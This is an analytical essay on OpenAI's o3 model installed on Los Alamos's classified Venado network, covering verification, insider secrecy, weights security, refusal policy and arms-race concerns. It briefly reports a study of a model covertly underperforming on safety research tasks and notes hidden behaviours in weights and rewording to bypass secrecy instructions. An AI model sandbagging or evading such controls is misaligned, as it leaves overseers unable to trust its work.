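The officials who brought OpenAI's models to Venado have explained their reasons in interviews, press releases and a recorded discussion. Critics have mostly written about the use of frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time) in the armed forces or in nuclear work generally, so many of their objections apply to Venado only indirectly.

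### The case for the deployment

By the end of the Second World War, the US government had paid for early work on nuclear energy, radar and computing, and it then found ways to pass the results to industry. In AI, companies took the lead. Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division at Los Alamos, told Vox that for the first time on a big scale "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". Jason Pruet, then director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, said in an interview, *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (2025), that companies were so far ahead, and investing so much, that he saw partnership with them as the only possible path. He also wanted the government to pay for machines that universities could use, so that private industry would not own the foundations of science.

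OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026), a recorded discussion between Thom Mason of Los Alamos and Kim Budil, the director of Lawrence Livermore, has the fullest version of the argument about rivals. Mason argues that a small lead can compound into a large one because discoveries lead to better tools, which speed up the next discoveries. If one country's technology improves by 5% a year and another's by 4%, the first is about 5% ahead after five years and about 21% ahead after twenty. Mason thinks the United States overwhelmed the Soviet Union this way, while nuclear deterrence gave it the time to do so.

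Mason also expects AI to make rivals harder to monitor. A country that wants a new material for hypersonic missiles normally leaves clues in the research it does along the way. If AI lets its scientists skip many of those steps, it will leave fewer clues. He argues that the laboratories should use AI as intensively as they can, since that is the best way to learn what others might do with it.

The last part of the case concerns classified work. Mason expects companies to sell the laboratories AI tools for finance and maintenance, and scientists to adopt research tools without urging. Weapons work is different, he said, because "there is no commercial market for nuclear weapons". No company will develop tools for it unprompted, and classification rules slow anyone who tries. Budil complained that the laboratories buy smart machines and then "take all the smart parts out of them that talk".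 A general model on a classified network avoids part of this problem because OpenAI has already developed it for other customers.

In January 2025, OpenAI called the nuclear security work "highly consequential" and said supporting it was part of the company's commitment to national security. It also hoped the partnership would let it help guide AI's effect on geopolitics and would lead to joint safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Robbins of NNSA expected the partnership to help all three weapons laboratories with their most pressing national security problems.

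Industry's lead is hard to dispute, but there is less public evidence for the argument about rivals. Mason said he was "pretty sure" that people in other countries were working on similar weapons research with AI, though he added that they were unlikely to issue press releases. Even if both points are right, they support using good AI tools on secret problems in general. They don't show that o3 is good enough at those problems, and the laboratories have published no measurements of its performance on them.

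### Whether experts can check the answers

Language models sometimes hallucinate, stating things they have made up as confidently as facts. In Talking Policy's podcast interview *Nuclear Security in the 21st Century* (2026), Mason said that this was improving but that mistakes were still possible. He thought the laboratories were well prepared because they have never relied on computer output alone. They spend heavily on experiments to make sure their simulations "aren't just video games".

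Engineers call these checks verification and validation. Verification tests whether a program solves its equations correctly, for example by running it on a problem with a known answer. Validation tests whether the equations describe the real object, by comparing the results with an experiment. One of the two directors at the OpenAI event argued that AI makes validation more important. Scientists can trace a physics program's result back to basic principles, but they don't understand well how an AI model produces its results.

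The same event included a demonstration of how the checks might work. It used URSA, an AI system for scientific research, to try to improve an explosive charge that produces a penetrating jet. URSA searched the literature, proposed designs, tested them by calculation and used the results to propose better ones. The calculations were fast because they came from a neural network that imitates a full physics simulation. Such networks can fail on unfamiliar designs, so someone has to rerun the best designs in the full simulation and then fire a real charge to check the simulation. The speakers did not say whether URSA runs on Venado or uses o3.

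Work on whole nuclear weapons is ultimately checked against data from the old nuclear tests. These data are most useful for weapons close to the tested designs, and the laboratories are moving away from those designs. In April 2026 NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, said that "the era of stockpile stewardship is over". Mason agreed that this was largely a statement of fact, since Los Alamos is designing a new submarine-launched warhead, the W93, and making new components instead of reusing old ones. If o3 contributes to new designs, its most original suggestions may be the hardest to check.

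Checking a model's work is also more likely to reveal errors than omissions. A scientist who asks a model to search 50 old reports for signs of corrosion can look up each passage it cites, but would have to read all 50 to notice one it overlooked. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that a later model did worse work on some tasks without disclosing it, though the model and setting differed from Venado's.

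The quality of the checks depends on the people who do them. According to Talking Policy, Mason said that more than half of Los Alamos staff had been there for less than five years, although some arrived with experience, and that new staff needed two or three years to learn the job. He worried about how future physicists would learn if AI could do all their exercises. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of the National Security AI Office, made a similar point to Vox about the routine work that taught junior scientists their craft.

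Budil wants the experts who check o3's work to move faster. She told the OpenAI audience that staff in weapons work are cautious because mistakes can have serious consequences. The laboratories used to let them adopt new tools at their own pace, but she does not think that will work now. Her caution about errors and her wish for speed are both reasonable, but they conflict. Experts can probably catch most of o3's serious mistakes if they have enough time, and managers who expect faster results may give them less.

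### Secrets inside the network and copies of the weights

A closed network makes it much harder for outsiders to read o3's answers or steal its weights, but it does less to stop secrets from reaching people inside the network who shouldn't see them.

In the US, reading a secret document requires both a security clearance and a "need to know", meaning that the reader needs the document for their job. A model connected to a search program could weaken this rule. For example, an engineer at Livermore might ask why a part corrodes, and the program might find the best explanation in a Los Alamos report that the engineer is not allowed to read. If the program passes the report to the model, the answer may reveal the report's contents. Telling the model to keep the report secret is weak protection, because users can often get around such instructions by rewording the question. It is safer for the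 search program to check the user's permissions first, so that the model never receives the report.

Even with permission checks, a model can combine several documents that a user is allowed to read into a conclusion more sensitive than any of them. The record of users' questions also needs protection, since a spy could learn from it which problems worry the weapons designers. Los Alamos has not disclosed whether o3 can search its files or how it keeps the three laboratories' users separate.

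The problem would be harder with a model trained on secret data, because nobody can set access permissions for only part of what a model has learned. Los Alamos wants to develop such models. Its fact sheet *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), which seeks sustained investment in the laboratory, proposes using the laboratory's "unique weapons testing data" to build frontier-class models for defence and research. The proposal does not mention o3 or explain how the laboratory would control access to the new models.

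*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is one of the few outside assessments to name Venado. Written by a research intern, it warns that air-gapped, or closed, networks are still vulnerable to cyberattack. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 and probably crossed the gap on a USB drive. New models for Venado also have to cross the gap physically. A scan on arrival can find ordinary malicious code but is much less likely to find a hidden behaviour trained into a model's weights, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code.

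CSIS is more concerned about the less protected systems around the secret ones, such as the cloud services where companies and laboratories exchange data. A foreign hacker looking for OpenAI's commercial secrets might break into one of these and get close to nuclear work. American officials could then mistake industrial espionage for preparations to attack the nuclear arsenal and retaliate more strongly than they otherwise would. The prospect of stronger retaliation may deter some hackers, but it also makes any intrusion more dangerous.

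Installing a model on Venado also creates another copy of its weights to guard. Anyone who stole them could run the model without OpenAI's monitoring and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Los Alamos is probably one of the safer places to keep a copy, and CSIS expects attackers to prefer the laboratories' less secure partners. OpenAI has released much better models since o3, so a stolen copy of o3 would be worth less now than in May 2025. Installing a newer model would make Venado a more valuable target again.

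### Whether OpenAI can limit how the laboratories use it

OpenAI promised to review nuclear uses of its models, but it cannot see most of them because the network is closed. It can set terms before delivery, train the model to refuse some requests, and withhold newer versions if it is dissatisfied. Its researchers with security clearances can examine a proposed use only if the laboratory shows it to them.

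Models that refuse dangerous requests are a problem in weapons work. Refusing to explain how explosives compress plutonium protects the public when a stranger asks, but it obstructs an authorised programme when a Los Alamos designer asks as a routine part of the job. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has disclosed whether Venado's copy of o3 refuses the same requests as the public version.

The Department of Defense, another OpenAI customer, wanted a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). Biddle, a reporter for The Intercept, found the phrase in records that the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The records include an update to a two-year contract worth up to $200 million, which contains the phrase and is separate from the Los Alamos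 agreement.

OpenAI denies that it ever accepted the wording. A spokesman told Biddle that the document appeared to be an earlier draft, and that the Pentagon had removed the phrase after OpenAI objected. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. It is unclear whether the clause was ever binding, but by OpenAI's own account the Pentagon did propose it.

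Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had a more serious dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to extend its AI agreements to classified networks in 2026. Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The courts have divided over this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security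 risk. On 13 October, according to The Next Web, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The appeals court was not considering Venado, but its reasoning poses a problem for any company that promises to supervise how a government uses its model, because the more power a supplier keeps over a model after delivery, the more reason the government has to distrust it. OpenAI avoids that objection because it cannot alter o3 on Venado from outside, but for the same reason it cannot enforce its own policy there.

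A good argument for this arrangement is that elected officials, unlike a company's managers, answer to voters for nuclear policy. But voters cannot judge secret uses, so the practical check on Venado is the government's internal oversight, plus OpenAI's review if the laboratory cooperates. OpenAI has not reported whether it has reviewed, changed or rejected any use since the installation.

### Launch decisions, new weapons and catastrophic risk

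Public fear about AI and nuclear weapons is mostly about launch decisions. Nobody has reported that Venado is used for these. Mason told Talking Policy that the weapons laboratories play no part in decisions to use nuclear weapons, which are made by the military and ultimately the president. He doubted that leaders in any country would hand the decision to AI. His interviewer had cited a study, reported by The Guardian, in which leading AI models often chose nuclear strikes in simulated war games. Such studies concern command decisions, so they are poor evidence about a model that helps with research.

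Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, agrees that nobody is proposing to let AI launch weapons. In Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, he described a range of uses from the harmless, such as correcting the grammar of a policy memo, to the stupid, such as letting AI control a launch. The article places the Genesis Mission's nuclear projects between these extremes. Lin worries that many people treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth", which would be especially dangerous when officials are judging whether an attack is under way.

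Some AI work comes closer to such judgments. CSIS reports that researchers at Sandia are developing AI for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command and control. Angry Planet's *All Watched Over By Machines of Loving Grace* quotes General Anthony Cotton, who led the military command responsible for nuclear forces, as saying in 2024 that advanced AI would give "decision advantage". Sandia shares Venado, but there is no public evidence that its command-and-control project uses the machine or an OpenAI model.

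Staff at Los Alamos seemed untroubled when Keating visited in January 2026. Bob Webster, then deputy director for weapons, told Vox, "They think we're building Skynet," referring to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and said this was not happening at all. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the National Security AI Office, said he had no estimate of the chance that AI leads to global catastrophe and could not recall discussing it with colleagues. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to run the laboratory's particle accelerator, called the technology "just more math". In 2024, the laboratory had similarly told Gizmodo that AI was a tool and the real threat was people.

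Others at the laboratory compared people who fear an AI catastrophe to the Manhattan Project scientists who worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists put that fear to rest by calculating that the reaction could not sustain itself, but nobody can do an equivalent calculation for AI. Pruet told Dickman in 2025 that researchers don't fully understand the technology and cannot predict what ten times more computing would produce. He also said that many thoughtful people saw "enormous risks for humanity" in it. Fairchild later said that nobody discussed the subject in the office Pruet ran.

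Fairchild's calm about Venado is easy to defend, because o3 is weaker than the models anyone can now use over the internet and it runs on an isolated network. The stronger objection is that if the laboratories come to depend on OpenAI's models and routinely install new ones, a much more capable successor could end up where outside researchers cannot observe its behaviour. Whether that is dangerous depends on how thoroughly the laboratories and OpenAI test each new model before installing it, and neither has published a testing procedure.

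Outside critics who write or speak about nuclear weapons and AI rarely mention Venado. Lin and Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI were both speaking about the Genesis Mission. Sokhansanj told Scientific American that faster research could produce dangerous knowledge, such as routes to biological weapons, and that the programme should spend some of its money on countermeasures and cybersecurity. In *Two Black Boxes*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Murphy writes that AI developers and nuclear policymakers need to understand each other's fields. Angry Planet mentions the Los Alamos agreement but mainly asks questions, including whether AI in nuclear systems will hallucinate as ChatGPT does. Vox and Gizmodo's reports on the OpenAI partnership did not quote Nuclear Watch New Mexico or the Los Alamos Study Group, two local groups critical of the laboratory's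 weapons work.

One arms control objection to Venado is that faster weapons research could speed up an arms race, even if AI never comes near a launch decision. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, has expired, and China is expanding its arsenal. One of the Genesis Mission's published challenges is to get new designs from the laboratories into production sooner. Mason told Talking Policy that deterrence need not lead to endless escalation, because the Cold War powers eventually agreed to limit their costs. But he also said that three nuclear powers are harder to stabilise than two, because each may feel that it needs enough weapons to counter both of the others.

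His argument for using AI has the same difficulty. If American laboratories must push as hard as they can because they cannot see what China is doing, Chinese laboratories have the same reason to push. Mike Lang, Fairchild's superior, told Vox it was a mistake to frame AI development as an arms race, yet the laboratory called it a "pivotal race to gain advantage" in its August 2026 fact sheet. Pruet accepted that AI could give a country a decisive advantage but was increasingly uncomfortable with the idea of a race. He thought new kinds of international agreement might be the only way to manage the risks.
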